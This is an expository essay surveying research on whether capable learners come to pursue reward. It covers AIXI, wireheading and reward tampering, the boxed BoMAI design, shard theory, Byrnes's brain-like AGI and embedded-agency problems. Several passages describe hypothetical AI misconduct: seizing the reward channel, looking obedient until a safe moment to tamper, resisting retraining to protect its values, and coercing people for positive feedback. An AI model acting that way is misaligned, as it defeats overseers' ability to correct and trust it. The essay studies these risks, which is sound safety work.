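The objection is that people use reward to convey what they want, while AIXI solves a problem in which reward is just a quantity to maximize. The difference hardly matters for a game-playing program too weak to cheat, since its designers want a high score. It matters for the agents in Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's paper, which end up controlling the camera however carefully people choose the rewards. The commenter finds this unsurprising, because the problem those agents were solving never required reward to convey what people want.

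Developers can't ignore the reward signal, and according to the commenter, this is why they have settled on training a model on a large body of shared material and then giving it reinforcement learning in short episodes, with a fairly secure reward channel. People can judge a short episode fairly easily, and the shared material may make it easier to predict how the model will generalise. Developers may well move on to longer tasks, but only if their methods still convey what they want. The commenter therefore thinks a better ideal than AIXI would be the solution to an *assistance game*, in which a machine tries to serve a person's goals and must learn them from the person's behaviour.

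Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue that tampering is also a danger in assistance games. The commenter replies that they assume a very crude form of communication between person and machine. People know that they perceive the world through their own eyes and ears, and they still learn what other people want.

Nobody had replied to this objection under the announcement by 17 September 2026. *The hard core of alignment* appeared before the objection but contains a partial answer. It argues that as long as developers can reward only behaviour, seizing control of the reward remains a way to get more of it. It also doubts that anyone can specify the person in an assistance game precisely enough. For example, a machine that serves whoever has access to a certain terminal can seize the terminal and serve itself. A machine might learn from experience to distinguish the intended person from whoever controls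 the terminal, but once it is competent enough to do so, it may also be able to interfere with its training. The essay concedes that people somehow grow up to be kind without remaining obedient all their lives, and that rewarding a model's reasoning as well as its results may deserve more credit than theorists have given it.

The defenders of convergence are right that training uses the recorded reward, whatever the developer meant by it. The commenter is also right that developers abandon methods that produce disobedient systems, and this influences which systems exist. But developers can do this only if they notice the disobedience while they can still correct it, and an agent that waited for a safe moment to test the camera could look obedient until then.

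### An agent in a sealed room

If powerful learners do pursue reward, designers can influence their behaviour by controlling what earns it. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) uses this idea to design BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and enters rewards. When the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining cycles get a reward of 0.

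BoMAI maximizes only the reward for the current episode. Even if it found a way to persuade the operator to build something outside that would take over the world, this would not increase its reward, because the episode's rewards would all be settled before the operator could leave the room.

BoMAI learns with the help of a mentor, another person who chooses the actions in some episodes. The more BoMAI expects to learn from such an episode, the more likely it is to hand over control. Because there is only a limited amount to learn, it hands over control less and less often. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would, provided that the true environment and the mentor's policy are among its hypotheses.

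The sealed room does not fully solve the problem of the screen and the camera. BoMAI might give weight to the hypothesis that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory holds later, after the operator has left and arranged for someone to change it. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this hypothesis fits the evidence as well as the true one. Cohen and colleagues therefore penalise hypotheses for the memory they use to predict what happens within an episode. If each extra unit of memory halves a hypothesis's weight, one that needs 20 more units than another starts with about a millionth of its weight, other things being equal. A hypothesis that tracks events both inside and outside the room should need more memory than one that doesn't have to track outside events until the episode ends.

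Given this, they prove that the probability that BoMAI eventually plans only with harmless hypotheses approaches 1 as the penalty becomes more severe. The proof assumes that every sufficiently accurate harmful hypothesis needs more memory than the true one. They report that among the better-performing programs on a public leaderboard of learning tasks, those for larger environments used more memory, but they present this only as a sign that the assumption can be tested.

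The result establishes little about BoMAI's early behavior, when it might still believe a harmful hypothesis. Cohen and colleagues expect it to learn quickly that rewards stop when the door opens, well before it understands the outside world in detail, but they have not proved this. BoMAI also has an incentive to give answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct. It needs far too much computation to run, but Cohen and colleagues hope that its safety features will carry over to practical systems, just as the theory of searching through every line of play came before AlphaZero.

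Developers could copy BoMAI's short episodes and sealed room today, but the design protects people only from an agent that pursues its reward. A network that had instead come to value the spread of its ideas would have good reason to persuade the operator to carry them out of the room, because it would value their spread even after the episode ended. If training gives networks goals other than reward, BoMAI's main safeguard could fail even if the mathematics is correct.

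*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) proposes making AIXI more cautious instead of more short-sighted. It describes a pessimistic version of AIXI that sometimes defers to one or more safe mentors. Once this agent has learned to expect high rewards, it avoids unfamiliar situations where it cannot rule out low ones. AIXI behaves similarly under a dogmatic prior, but here the caution is intended, and the mentors provide some of the experience the agent would otherwise miss. This newer proposal also relies on the agent caring about reward, since otherwise the risk of low rewards would not deter it.

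### AIXI with other aims

Designers might also try to give the agent an aim other than reward. Wyeth and Hutter cite the argument by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne as a reason to do so, and in 2025 they extended AIXI to a wide class of *utility functions*. A utility function *u* assigns a number to each possible complete history, showing how desirable it is. The new agent follows the policy

$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi}\int u\,dP_{\xi}^{\pi}$$

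where *P* gives the probability of each complete history, under the universal mixture *ξ*, if the agent follows policy *π*. The integral is the average utility over all those histories. The utility function need not mention rewards at all.

Wyeth and Hutter prove that a best policy exists if the utility function *u* is continuous, which means that a long enough initial part of a history determines the whole history's utility to any desired precision. Without continuity, there may be no best policy. Suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it in cycle *t* is worth 1 − 1/*t*. Pressing it later is always worth more, but an agent that never presses it gets nothing.

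With general utilities, a policy's score can depend on whether the mixture's missing weight represents death or ignorance. Suppose a policy leads to a utility of 1 with probability 0.5 and a utility of 0.4 with probability 0.3, and the remaining 0.2 is missing. If the missing 0.2 is a chance of death, the designer has to assign a utility to the history ending there. If that utility is 0.6, the policy scores 0.5 + 0.12 + 0.12 = 0.74. If the missing 0.2 is ignorance, one option is to assume the worst possible continuation. If that has a utility of 0, the policy scores 0.62.

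For ordinary AIXI, whose lowest possible reward is 0, the pessimistic reading and the reading as death give the same answer, because the worst continuation is one with no further reward. For other utility functions, the pessimistic reading has an advantage. If a program can approximate the utility function from below, then under the pessimistic reading a program can also approximate the value of the best policy from below. The reading as death does not guarantee this. Wyeth and Hutter admit that ignorance alone does not justify pessimism.

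A different utility function is not enough to prevent wireheading. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent has no reward signal, but its utility depends only on its observations, so it uses the delusion box to forge them. Wyeth and Hutter's utility functions can also depend on actions. A designer could therefore give a low utility to any history in which the agent covers its camera, but would have to know in advance which sequences of actions would cover it.

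The extension also separates the claim that stronger learners come to predict and plan like AIXI from the claim that they come to pursue reward, since a learner could do the first while maximizing some other *u*. Nobody writes a *u* into a neural network, so if its behaviour fits one at all, that function comes from what training has stored in its parameters. Better prediction and planning would help such a network pursue its aim, whether or not that aim was reward.

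## The view that brain-like learners come to pursue concepts instead of reward

Through goal misgeneralisation, a program trained to win games might come to value winning, and a cleaning robot might come to value tidiness. AIXI would disregard either concept once that concept stopped predicting reward. It is less clear whether a practical approximation of AIXI would do so as readily, or whether it would permanently pursue such abstract concepts instead of reward.

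People who expect distraction often argue from the human brain. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives a detailed version of the argument in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), a series of essays he revised as recently as 2026. He thinks the brain runs a form of model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has yet reproduced on a computer, and he considers what an AI built on the same principles would pursue. He excludes today's language models from his claims because he regards them as a very different kind of algorithm.

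### How a concept acquires value

In Byrnes's account, the cortex learns a world model from scratch. The model consists of concepts, such as "football", "taxes" or "cake". The brain combines these into *thoughts*, his term for whatever a person is currently seeing, remembering or planning.

Other learning circuits assess each thought. They predict, for example, whether the thought will lead to a sweet taste or to pain, and how good it is overall. Reinforcement learning researchers would call the overall assessment a value function.

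The source of reward is innate. Byrnes places it mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which treat pain as bad and eating when hungry as good, and whose other drives include curiosity and several social ones. These regions do not represent concepts such as paintings or tax law, and influence them only by training the circuits that assess thoughts.

When someone bites into a cake and tastes sugar, the brain credits whatever thought is active at that moment, usually one about the cake. Byrnes calls this *credit assignment* and treats it as a mechanical process that can make mistakes. He repeats a story from the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who felt butterflies in her stomach on a date and thought she had found love, then discovered that evening that she was coming down with flu.

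The process also has built-in biases. Rats easily learn to freeze at a sound that comes before an electric shock, and to feel sick at a taste that comes before vomiting, but they do not easily learn to associate a sound with vomiting or a taste with a shock.

### One step of the arithmetic

Temporal-difference learning is a standard mathematical model of this process. The learner keeps an estimate *V*(*s*) of the future reward to expect from each situation *s*. When it moves from *s* to *s*′ and receives a reward *r*, it calculates an error and corrects the estimate:

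$$\delta=r+\gamma V(s')-V(s),\qquad V(s)\leftarrow V(s)+\alpha\,\delta$$

The error δ is the difference between what the learner now expects, including the reward it has just received, and what it expected a moment ago. The discount factor γ has the same role as before, and α sets the size of the correction. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* reports that the responses of some dopamine neurons closely parallel these prediction errors.

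Suppose a robot picks up litter, which leaves the room tidy, and a trainer then gives the robot a reward of 1. All values start at 0, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5.

- On the first run, picking up litter brings no reward and leads to a situation with a value of 0, so its value stays at 0. The tidy room brings a reward of 1 where the robot expected 0, so its value rises to 0.5.
- On the second run, picking up litter leads to a situation that now has a value of 0.5. The error is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the value of picking up litter rises to 0.225.

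Picking up litter has never been followed directly by reward, but it has gained value from the tidy room that comes after it. With many repetitions, the value of the tidy room approaches 1 and the value of picking up litter approaches 0.9.

A brain-like learner attaches values to concepts, which many situations can share. In a simple version, a thought is worth the sum of the values of its active concepts, and each concept receives the same correction. Suppose "tidy room" is worth 0.5 when the robot first notices that the trainer presses a button to deliver the reward. Both concepts are active when the reward of 1 arrives. The error is 0.5, so each concept gains 0.25. "Tidy room" is now worth 0.75 and "button press" 0.25. Together they predict the reward exactly, so learning stops.

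If the robot had noticed the button only after "tidy room" reached 1, the error would have been 0 and "button press" would have gained no value, even if the robot's world model correctly represented that the button delivers the reward. Psychologists call this effect *blocking*. Byrnes thinks credit assignment has a similar "finders keepers" character, so the first concept to predict a reward well tends to keep the credit.

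### How a brain-like learner judges a plan

A brain-like learner judges a plan by imagining its consequences and applying the values it has now. Byrnes stresses that these values need not match the reward the plan would bring. The learner's world model can even predict that reward correctly without changing how the learner judges the plan.

Suppose a box calculates an agent's reward. An agent like AIXI predicts the box's output, so it can see an advantage in rewiring the box to give the maximum. A second agent might instead use the box itself to score the futures it imagines. When it imagines rewiring the box, it scores that future with the current box, which gives no credit for the higher numbers a rewired box would produce. Byrnes's learner is closer to the second agent, but credit assignment keeps adjusting its box to fit the rewards that actually arrive.

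A brain-like learner also values thoughts about outcomes, not only the outcomes themselves. "I'm going to the gym" may have little appeal to someone who likes the sound of "I'm going to the gym to get strong", though both describe the same trip. Byrnes suggests that this can make preferences circular. A person may prefer five lovely plates plus ten ugly ones to the five lovely plates alone, because the larger set contains more. The same person may prefer five passable plates to the mixed set, because their average quality is higher, and five lovely plates to five passable ones. Byrnes acknowledges that nobody has run this exact experiment. AIXI could not have circular preferences, because it gives each action a single value for a given history, however the action is described.

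Credit assignment can also turn a means into an end. Byrnes recalls that when he first had a smartphone, he took it out to check Twitter, but after a while he was reaching for it without knowing why. He doubts that the brain deeply distinguishes between what it values as a means and what it values for its own sake. If he is right, a learner could keep valuing a step after it had stopped being useful.

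### Justice, mathematics and cocaine

In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes argues that higher values depend on reward, and that desires for friendship and justice come from innate drives just as hunger does. He points out that if programmers set MuZero's reward to 0 in every situation, it would produce random outputs forever and never start fighting for justice.

A child who shares fairly might please other people, and innate social drives would then attach value to fairness. Years later, that person may object to an unjust law in a distant country, because the concept of justice now covers cases far from the sharing that first gave it value. Curiosity could attach value to mathematics in the same way. Someone who enjoyed solving puzzles as a child may later spend an evening on a proof that nobody else will read.

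These examples are less decisive than they look. Byrnes also thinks human social drives respond to what a person is thinking about, so caring about justice may bring some reward even if nobody notices.

Byrnes separates knowledge from value more clearly with the example of cocaine, which he has never taken. He is confident that it would give him very intense feelings, but imagining himself taking it leaves him mostly indifferent. He infers that credit assignment responds strongly to direct experience and only weakly to reading about it, which would explain why people become addicted by using cocaine and not by studying it. Reading can still change a decision if it connects a plan to something that already has a value. For example, a person who reads that a mushroom is deadly will leave it alone because dying already has a very low value.

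A reward maximizer might decline cocaine too, because addiction would reduce its total reward. A better test is the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give a person a lifetime of wonderful but simulated experiences. People usually say they would refuse to enter it. Byrnes's account easily explains the refusal, because people value their families and projects and would be leaving them behind. But people might also be trying to maximize reward and doing it badly, because the family grief they imagine vividly outweighs a much larger number of pleasures they imagine only faintly. If so, a more capable reasoner would enter the machine.

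Byrnes accepts that people want to feel good, other things being equal, and he expects a brain-like AI to have a similar *weak wireheading drive*. A *strong* drive would make the AI give up anything for a higher reward signal. He thinks this would be easy to avoid, because credit assignment only needs to give value to something other than the reward signal at least once.

This distinction is only somewhat reassuring. An AI that cared nine times as much about its reward signal as about everything else would have only a weak drive by this definition, yet it would give up nearly everything else for reward. Byrnes warns that wireheading could be catastrophic. An AI that expected people to switch it off and fix the fault would have a reason to seize control first.

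### Turner's argument about reward

Byrnes's argument is about learners that plan, but Alex Turner reached a similar conclusion about simpler learners in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). A note he added in September 2023 limits the essay to *model-free policy-gradient* methods, which adjust a network directly so that actions followed by high reward become more likely.

Turner thinks the word "reward" misleads people because it suggests pleasure, and he proposes "cognition-updater" instead. Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts litter in a bin. Just before each press, the robot's network has been recognising litter and steering an arm towards the bin, so the resulting update makes these computations more likely to recur in similar situations. The network has not been planning to get the button pressed, so the update does not reinforce such plans. If the robot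 later works out what the button does, its training will have given it no motive to press it.

Turner also disputes two common reasons for expecting trained agents to seek reward. One is that some learning algorithms provably converge on the policy with the most reward. *Value iteration*, for example, repeatedly passes the value of each state back to the states that lead to it. If a very rewarding drug existed on the other side of the world, its value would eventually reach the agent's location, and the agent would set off to get it. But the proofs assume that the algorithm takes every state into account. A real learner that has never tried the drug has no such value to pass back, and a robot that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

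The other reason is that training selects for networks that get high reward. Turner replies that it selects equally for anything that always goes with reward. If a robot gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, training favours reaching the goal and reaching red objects as much as seeking reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but it did not produce people who care about that most. This is a good reply to the claim that selection alone guarantees reward-seeking, but it leaves open what training will produce when the things that accompany reward stop occurring together.

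Turner expects AIXI to kill everyone and take over its reward signal, but he knows of no reason to think that systems trained by reinforcement learning approach AIXI in the limit. He suspects that the key factor is how much of its computation a system uses to search for plans while it runs. He counts a full search for the highest explicit reward as optimising reward, but not AlphaZero's search, which relies on a network's learned judgement of positions. Others do count AlphaZero, because it chooses moves by their estimated chance of winning. In chess the two descriptions predict the same moves, since the rules determine who has won.

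### Shard theory and Turner's revisions

Turner and Quintin Pope developed these ideas into *shard theory*, an account of what a trained agent comes to value. A shard is a group of computations that past rewards strengthened together, and that influences decisions in situations like those where it developed. A robot might have one shard that activates when it sees litter and another that activates near people. Its choice depends on which shards are active and how strongly each favours a given plan, so the robot may not maximize any single quantity.

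An agent could also have a shard for reward. Turner expected this shard to be secondary in most cases, because the agent would learn to value things like tidy rooms before it learned what reward was. Researchers who work on AIXI complain that shard theory is much less rigorously defined than their own framework. Shard theory has no equation like AIXI's for calculating an agent's choices.

Turner has since withdrawn his argument about the order of learning, at least for language models. These models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so thoughts about reward can be present from the start, and reinforcement learning can strengthen them. Models may also learn the stereotype that clever AIs always try to get reward, and come to behave that way. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement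 learning will not produce it spontaneously.

Turner also separates reward-seeking from *specification gaming*, in which a system finds an unintended way to satisfy the stated task. A model that writes the expected answers into its code to pass a test is gaming the specification, but it may do this without pursuing the reward signal. By his definition, a reward optimiser reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward.

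Some critics think the argument fails even for the simple training methods to which Turner restricted it, because such a method can produce a network that itself learns from reward. Suppose a network repeatedly chooses between two levers, only one of which gives a reward, and the rewarding lever changes from time to time. A network with no inputs can only learn to favour one lever and has to be retrained after every change. A network with memory that receives its past rewards as input can learn to switch levers after perhaps five failures in a row, with no further change to its parameters. The critics conclude that this network optimises reward, although its training method includes no model of the environment.

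As they argue, the training method does not settle how the trained network works, but their example does not show what the network values. Finding the right lever is the only way to get reward in this task, so a network that wanted reward for its own sake would behave the same way as one that had learned a good rule for choosing levers.

### Utility functions that agents have to learn

An agent that plans has another reason to depend on learned values. It receives reward only for what actually happens, so it has to score the futures it imagines itself. Some critics of AIXI as a model of real agents argue that no designer could write this scoring function in advance for a complex real-world goal, and that the agent will have to learn it.

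Their example is an agent meant to fill the universe with paperclips. If its utility function scores what it currently observes, the agent loses utility whenever it looks away from its paperclips, even to make more of them. If the function scores the agent's internal picture of the world, the designer has to know beforehand how a far more intelligent system will represent paperclips. The function may also stop working when the agent learns something that changes how it represents the world. Chess avoids these problems because its rules define both the positions and the winner.

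The argument does not apply directly to Hutter's AIXI, which has no built-in utility function of this kind and learns to predict its reward along with its other percepts. It does apply to versions of AIXI with other aims. Wyeth and Hutter define utility functions over complete histories, so these functions can take account of paperclips that are out of sight, but someone still has to specify which histories contain many paperclips.

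A practical agent would instead fit a utility function to examples of situations and their scores, probably with a neural network. The agent's values could then change with experience, for better or worse. Proponents of this view see that as an advantage, because people could correct the agent's values by giving it more examples. They also expect the learned utility function to generalise about as well as the agent's other abilities, if the agent learns both in the same way.

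But a planner will tend to exploit any errors in the function it uses to score plans. Suppose an agent compares plans that are all really worth 0.5, and its scores contain independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. If it considers ten plans, the highest score will be about 0.65 on average. If it considers 1,000, the highest score will be about 0.82, although the chosen plan is still worth only 0.5.

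Real errors may be worse, because a planner can look for situations unlike any of the examples, where the function gives a high score for no good reason. The agent would then be pursuing neither reward nor the concept its designers had in mind. An agent that does badly at first may instead learn to give everything a low score, and so never try the actions that would have worked.

Designers can reduce both problems by penalising large departures from familiar behaviour and making the agent explore. Some who stress the need for learned utility functions also expect that an agent exploiting errors would act incoherently, which would limit its power. But incoherent actions can still do great damage before experience corrects the scores that led to them.

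### Why concepts do not acquire value in AIXI

None of this has a counterpart in AIXI. A reward gives AIXI evidence about its environment but does not in itself reinforce the action that came before it. AIXI also has no separate training period in which it could form lasting habits.

A program in AIXI's mixture may well represent tidiness, or even simulate a person who loves tidy rooms. Such a program would help AIXI predict the person's actions, but AIXI would still pursue tidy rooms only for the reward it expected from them.

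Blocking cannot happen in AIXI either. The button hypothesis keeps its share of the weight, however well "tidy room" has predicted reward, until the two hypotheses predict different rewards. AIXI can then change its behaviour at once.

### Would more training or reflection correct the values?

People who expect stronger learners to converge on reward can reply that the temporal-difference update also corrects misplaced values. Suppose "tidy room" is worth 1 and "button press" 0, as in the case of blocking. The robot then encounters a tidy room in which nobody presses the button, and gets no reward. The error is −1, and the value of "tidy room" falls to 0.5. The next time the room is tidy and the trainer presses the button, the error is 0.5, so "tidy room" rises to 0.75 and "button press" to 0.25. After ten such pairs, "tidy room" is worth about 0.06 and "button press" about 0.94. According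 to the argument from generalisation, varied training will contain many such cases.

Byrnes agrees about the direction of the change. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), he describes learning as a process that sculpts an AI's motivations to match future reward more and more closely, and he warns that the match can become too close. If human feedback is part of the reward, for example, the AI might kidnap people and force them to give positive feedback. But without any sculpting, the AI's values would stay as random as they were at the start. Byrnes therefore wants the AI's values to approach the reward function without ever matching it perfectly.

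A capable agent could notice on reflection that it values tidy rooms only because they used to bring reward, but noticing this would not remove the value. People who learn why humans evolved a taste for sugar still like sugar. Byrnes expects that a brain-like AI could study its own reasoning errors and become more consistent, as some people do. This would make it better at pursuing the values it had, whether or not they included reward.

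Reflection could also lead an agent to resist further training. Turner argues that a robot that values tidy rooms and understands how training works will foresee that pressing its own reward button would make it care about button presses. It would then keep fewer rooms tidy, so pressing the button is a bad idea by its present values. Byrnes adds that an agent might sabotage credit assignment to preserve its goals. It might even seize the button to prevent anyone else from changing its values, which an observer could mistake for the first step of wireheading.

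Such resistance is not certain. People fear brainwashing, but they are often glad their desires have changed over the years. An agent also cannot protect its values until it understands how training affects them and can interfere. Turner therefore advises keeping the button out of a learner's reach until it can foresee what pressing the button would do, since an early accidental press could teach it to press again.

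The outcome may depend on how far training has gone when the learner begins to protect its values. If the robot in the example began after three pairs of tidy rooms, it would value "tidy room" at about 0.42 and "button press" at about 0.58, and would have reason to preserve both.

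## The view that an agent inside the world departs from AIXI

A robot that resists further training has to know that events in the world can change how it makes choices. AIXI cannot represent this, because Hutter's definition places it outside its environment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but has no reason to fear anything in the game. Any agent that engineers build will run on a physical machine that heats its surroundings, and the agent will stop working if that machine breaks.

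Eliezer Yudkowsky, Rob Bensinger and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, argued that this difference changes behaviour. In their view, AIXI makes some mistakes because it is outside the world, so even a closer approximation with more computing power would make the same mistakes.

### What AIXI can represent about itself

AIXI can learn a good deal about its own body. Its hypotheses include programs that simulate the robot's camera, arm and wiring. They also include programs in which a falling anvil cuts the wire to the arm, after which AIXI's actions have no effect.

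None of AIXI's hypotheses can represent the anvil as changing how AIXI chooses. Its equation maximizes over actions in every remaining cycle, so AIXI plans as if it will keep calculating the best action from its complete history until the end. It cannot correct this assumption by finding a program that describes it exactly, because AIXI is not computable. AIXItl cannot either, because it is longer and slower than the programs it considers. Soares infers that neither agent would pay a penny to shield its own code from cosmic rays. Neither would value a faster processor unless a trainer rewarded it for getting one.

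Three anonymous AIXI specialists commented on the argument. One replied that an environment in which action 1 starts to have the effect of action 2 after cycle 718 is just another computable environment. AIXI can therefore learn about any damage that alters its actions in a computable way.

This works for a crossed wire but not for every injury. If a blow erased half of AIXI's memory, it would then act as AIXI does with half a history, and no program can calculate those actions exactly. The specialist accepts that AIXI cannot fully understand its own workings, but thinks people can't either.

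### The anvil problem

In the *anvil problem*, a robot that runs AIXI and has never been badly damaged finds an anvil. It considers dropping the anvil on its own computer to see what happens. AIXI's hypotheses predict percepts, so AIXI predicts what it would see afterwards and how much reward it would get.

Bensinger argues that AIXI will give too little weight to the correct prediction, which is that all its percepts will end when the anvil lands. A program that predicts this has to match everything AIXI has seen so far and also include the stop, which a program that continues as before does not need.

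If the addition takes 10 bits, the fatal hypothesis has about a thousandth of the other's weight. An agent that earns 0.6 per cycle and has 1,000 cycles left would risk losing 600, but its expected loss would be only about 0.6. It would drop the anvil if it expected to learn something worth more than one cycle's reward. It might even suppose that it could move heavier objects once its body was destroyed.

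The argument depends on "continuing as before" being the simpler prediction, which is doubtful once AIXI knows some physics. If the shortest program that fits its history simulates a camera attached to a computer, that program would need an exception to produce normal pictures after an anvil had crushed both, so a blank picture would be the simpler prediction. One specialist points out that, for AIXI, death is effectively the same as receiving the same empty observation and the same low reward for ever. AIXI can therefore avoid the anvil without understanding that it would die. The danger is greatest early on, before AIXI has learned how cameras and computers break.

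The specialists also answered that a first fatal mistake can surprise any learner. Parents watch over toddlers for this reason, and a trainer could give AIXI very low rewards whenever it approached something dangerous. Bensinger objects that small punishments near a cliff do not rule out a large reward at the bottom. He adds that AIXI might test what happens without the person who punishes it, but this repeats the wireheading argument, which would apply even if nothing could damage AIXI.

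People have an advantage over AIXI because they see others die and conclude that they will die too, whereas AIXI cannot treat itself as one of a class of similar minds. But Hutter, in conversation with Wyeth, pointed out that people long believed in an immaterial soul and mostly got along fine. Critics replied that pain was largely what protected them, since people who cannot feel it often injure themselves severely. Wyeth thinks a designer could give AIXI similar protection by connecting damage sensors to its reward, without having to explain to AIXI what its body is.

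### An environment that reads the agent's code

Soares describes a failure that no amount of caution or training would prevent. In his *precommitment game*, a robot called Rob carries cargo worth $1, and another called Omega carries cargo worth $100. Omega will trade if it is sure that Rob will drop his cargo. Rob's program is too large for Omega to simulate, so Omega inspects the first eight registers of Rob's memory and trades only if they contain a short program that is certain to drop the cargo on the next step and then wait.

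Rob therefore has to replace his program for one step and restore it afterwards. A tiny fixed program can do this if its author knows the rules. If Rob runs AIXItl, he never gets the $100, however often he plays, because AIXItl controls only what it sends to its output register and cannot change the rest of its memory.

The heat from an agent's computer can cause a similar problem even if nobody reads its code. In Soares's second game, Rob and Omega each get 2 if both cooperate. Rob can get 3 by exploiting a cooperative Omega, but only after a long calculation that heats his machine. Omega therefore defects whenever Rob's machine heats up, and each of them gets 1. AIXItl runs a vast number of programs in every cycle, so its machine is always hot and it gets 1 every time.

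AIXItl's predictions in this game are correct. It receives a reward of 1 whatever action it takes, and further experience only confirms this. A larger AIXItl would calculate more and produce more heat, so a closer approximation to AIXI would not help.

One reply is to connect AIXItl's output to its own program memory. Soares answers that the agent would no longer be AIXItl after its first step, and that nobody could be sure its successor would even keep a model of the environment. A commenter proposes a safer arrangement in which AIXItl writes a temporary program for the robot and a protected backup then restores AIXItl. This might satisfy Omega, unless Omega also objected to the backup. Another commenter notes that people cannot rewrite their brains at will either, which Soares accepts, though he still wants an ideal agent to win.

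The games show that AIXItl is not the best agent of its size when its calculations have side effects. They do not show that such situations are common, or that a differently designed approximation would fail in them. For example, an agent whose actions included choosing how long to calculate could learn from its rewards to keep its temperature down.

### When the arm disobeys

Wyeth has proposed a way for AIXI to learn that the world can interfere with its choices. AIXI's definition determines what it does in histories that its own policy could produce, but not what it should do after an action it would not have chosen, for example if an engineer has put an electrode in its computer.

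The usual extension accepts the recorded actions without checking whether AIXI would have chosen them. Suppose AIXI would have moved its arm left, but the electrode made it move right. The recorded action is "right" and the camera shows the arm moving right, so AIXI notices nothing odd. It continues as if someone else had chosen the earlier actions badly and it now had control.

Wyeth's version ignores the recorded actions and uses the percepts to recalculate what it would have chosen in each past cycle. It now finds that it chose "left" and saw the arm go right, which rules out every program in which the arm always moves as chosen. The surviving programs include some in which the arm stops following AIXI's choices when someone tampers with the computer. After enough harmless experiments of this kind, AIXI should predict that crushing the computer would permanently stop the arm from following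 its choices. It then has a reason to avoid the anvil, although it still cannot represent that its choices come from the computer.

Wyeth argues that this agent would not conclude that physics moves the arm and that its choices never matter. To predict the arm from physics alone, a program would have to simulate the computer running AIXI, which no program can do exactly. When nobody is interfering, AIXI's calculated choice predicts the arm perfectly, so programs that use this choice gain weight.

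Wyeth proves that if the world alters his agent's actions in a computable way, the agent earns as much as ordinary AIXI would in an environment that had the interference among its rules. The step from there to avoiding anvils is informal, and has several limits:

- Engineers have to tamper with the computer harmlessly before they give the agent powerful tools.
- A real agent can only approximate its best action. If it later gets more computing power, it will calculate different past choices, and may mistake its earlier errors for interference. It might then seek ever more computing power to prevent them. Wyeth suspects this could happen under some approximation schemes but has not proved it.
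- The agent learns about its computer only when something alters its actions. Omega's inspection and the heat of Rob's machine leave the arm's movements unchanged, so the method would not help in Soares's games.

### Death as missing probability

The probability missing from AIXI's mixture can be read as a chance of death, because AIXI can take no further action if no percept arrives. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the probability missing in each cycle as AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying in that cycle.

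They prove that this gives every policy the same value it would have in an environment where the agent enters a permanent state with a reward of 0. The reward is 0 because a missing future adds nothing to the total, not because anyone chose that number.

Suppose an agent can earn 0.6 in each of the next 100 cycles, or press a switch that destroys it at once. Living is worth 60 and death 0, so it doesn't press the switch. If we subtract 1 from every reward, living is worth 100 × −0.4 = −40, but death is still worth 0, so the agent presses the switch. If death were impossible, the subtraction would lower the value of every course of action by 100 and leave the agent's choice unchanged. A designer could restore the original behaviour by adding an explicit death state with a reward of −1 in each remaining cycle.

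Martin and colleagues prove the general result for an agent that knows its environment. With non-negative rewards, the agent avoids certain death whenever it can expect positive reward by surviving, and with negative rewards, it takes the first action certain to kill it. They suggest that negative rewards might serve as a tripwire, leading an agent to terminate itself once it became intelligent enough to threaten people.

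AIXI has to estimate its chance of dying, but it only ever observes its own survival, which biases the estimate. If two hypotheses are identical except that one includes a 10 per cent risk of death in every cycle and the other includes none, each cycle that AIXI survives multiplies the odds in favour of the risky hypothesis by 0.9. After 100 cycles those odds have fallen by a factor of about 38,000, even if the risk is real and AIXI has been lucky. AIXI may still believe that some action it has never tried would kill it.

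Under this interpretation, AIXI assigns some probability to its own death, but the missing probability comes from programs that stall, and nothing ensures that they stall when an anvil falls on the agent. Whether the interpretation applies to an approximation depends on how the approximation makes its predictions. The probabilities in MC-AIXI-CTW always add up to 1, so that agent never expects its percepts to end, and shifting its rewards would not make it suicidal. The shift could matter to a practical learner whose training episodes can end early. The rewards it never collects count as 0, so if all its rewards are negative, it does best by ending the episode quickly.

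### Agents that predict themselves

The most direct way to put AIXI inside the world is to use programs that produce the agent's actions as well as its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call the result *joint AIXI*. Unlike Ortega's imitating agent, joint AIXI treats its own actions as evidence about which program is true.

Wyeth and Hutter show that joint AIXI can fail in an environment where each percept simply repeats the action just taken. For some sequences of actions, it never becomes permanently confident of this rule. An adversary would have to choose these sequences, and joint AIXI may never produce one itself. Rescaling its predictions to add up to 1 lets it learn any deterministic environment, whatever the actions are. They doubt that this fix works in environments that involve chance.

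Adversarial actions had to be allowed for because AIXI is harder to compute than any program in its mixture, so its hypotheses don't include its own behaviour. Reflective oracles remove this mismatch. If a program queries an oracle about whether the program is more likely than not to print a 1, and then does the opposite of what the answer predicts, no fixed answer can be right. A reflective oracle answers "yes" at random half the time, so the program prints a 1 exactly half the time and neither answer is false. Programs that query such an oracle can make consistent predictions about one another and about themselves. Reflective oracles also show that AIQI's grain-of-truth assumption is consistent.

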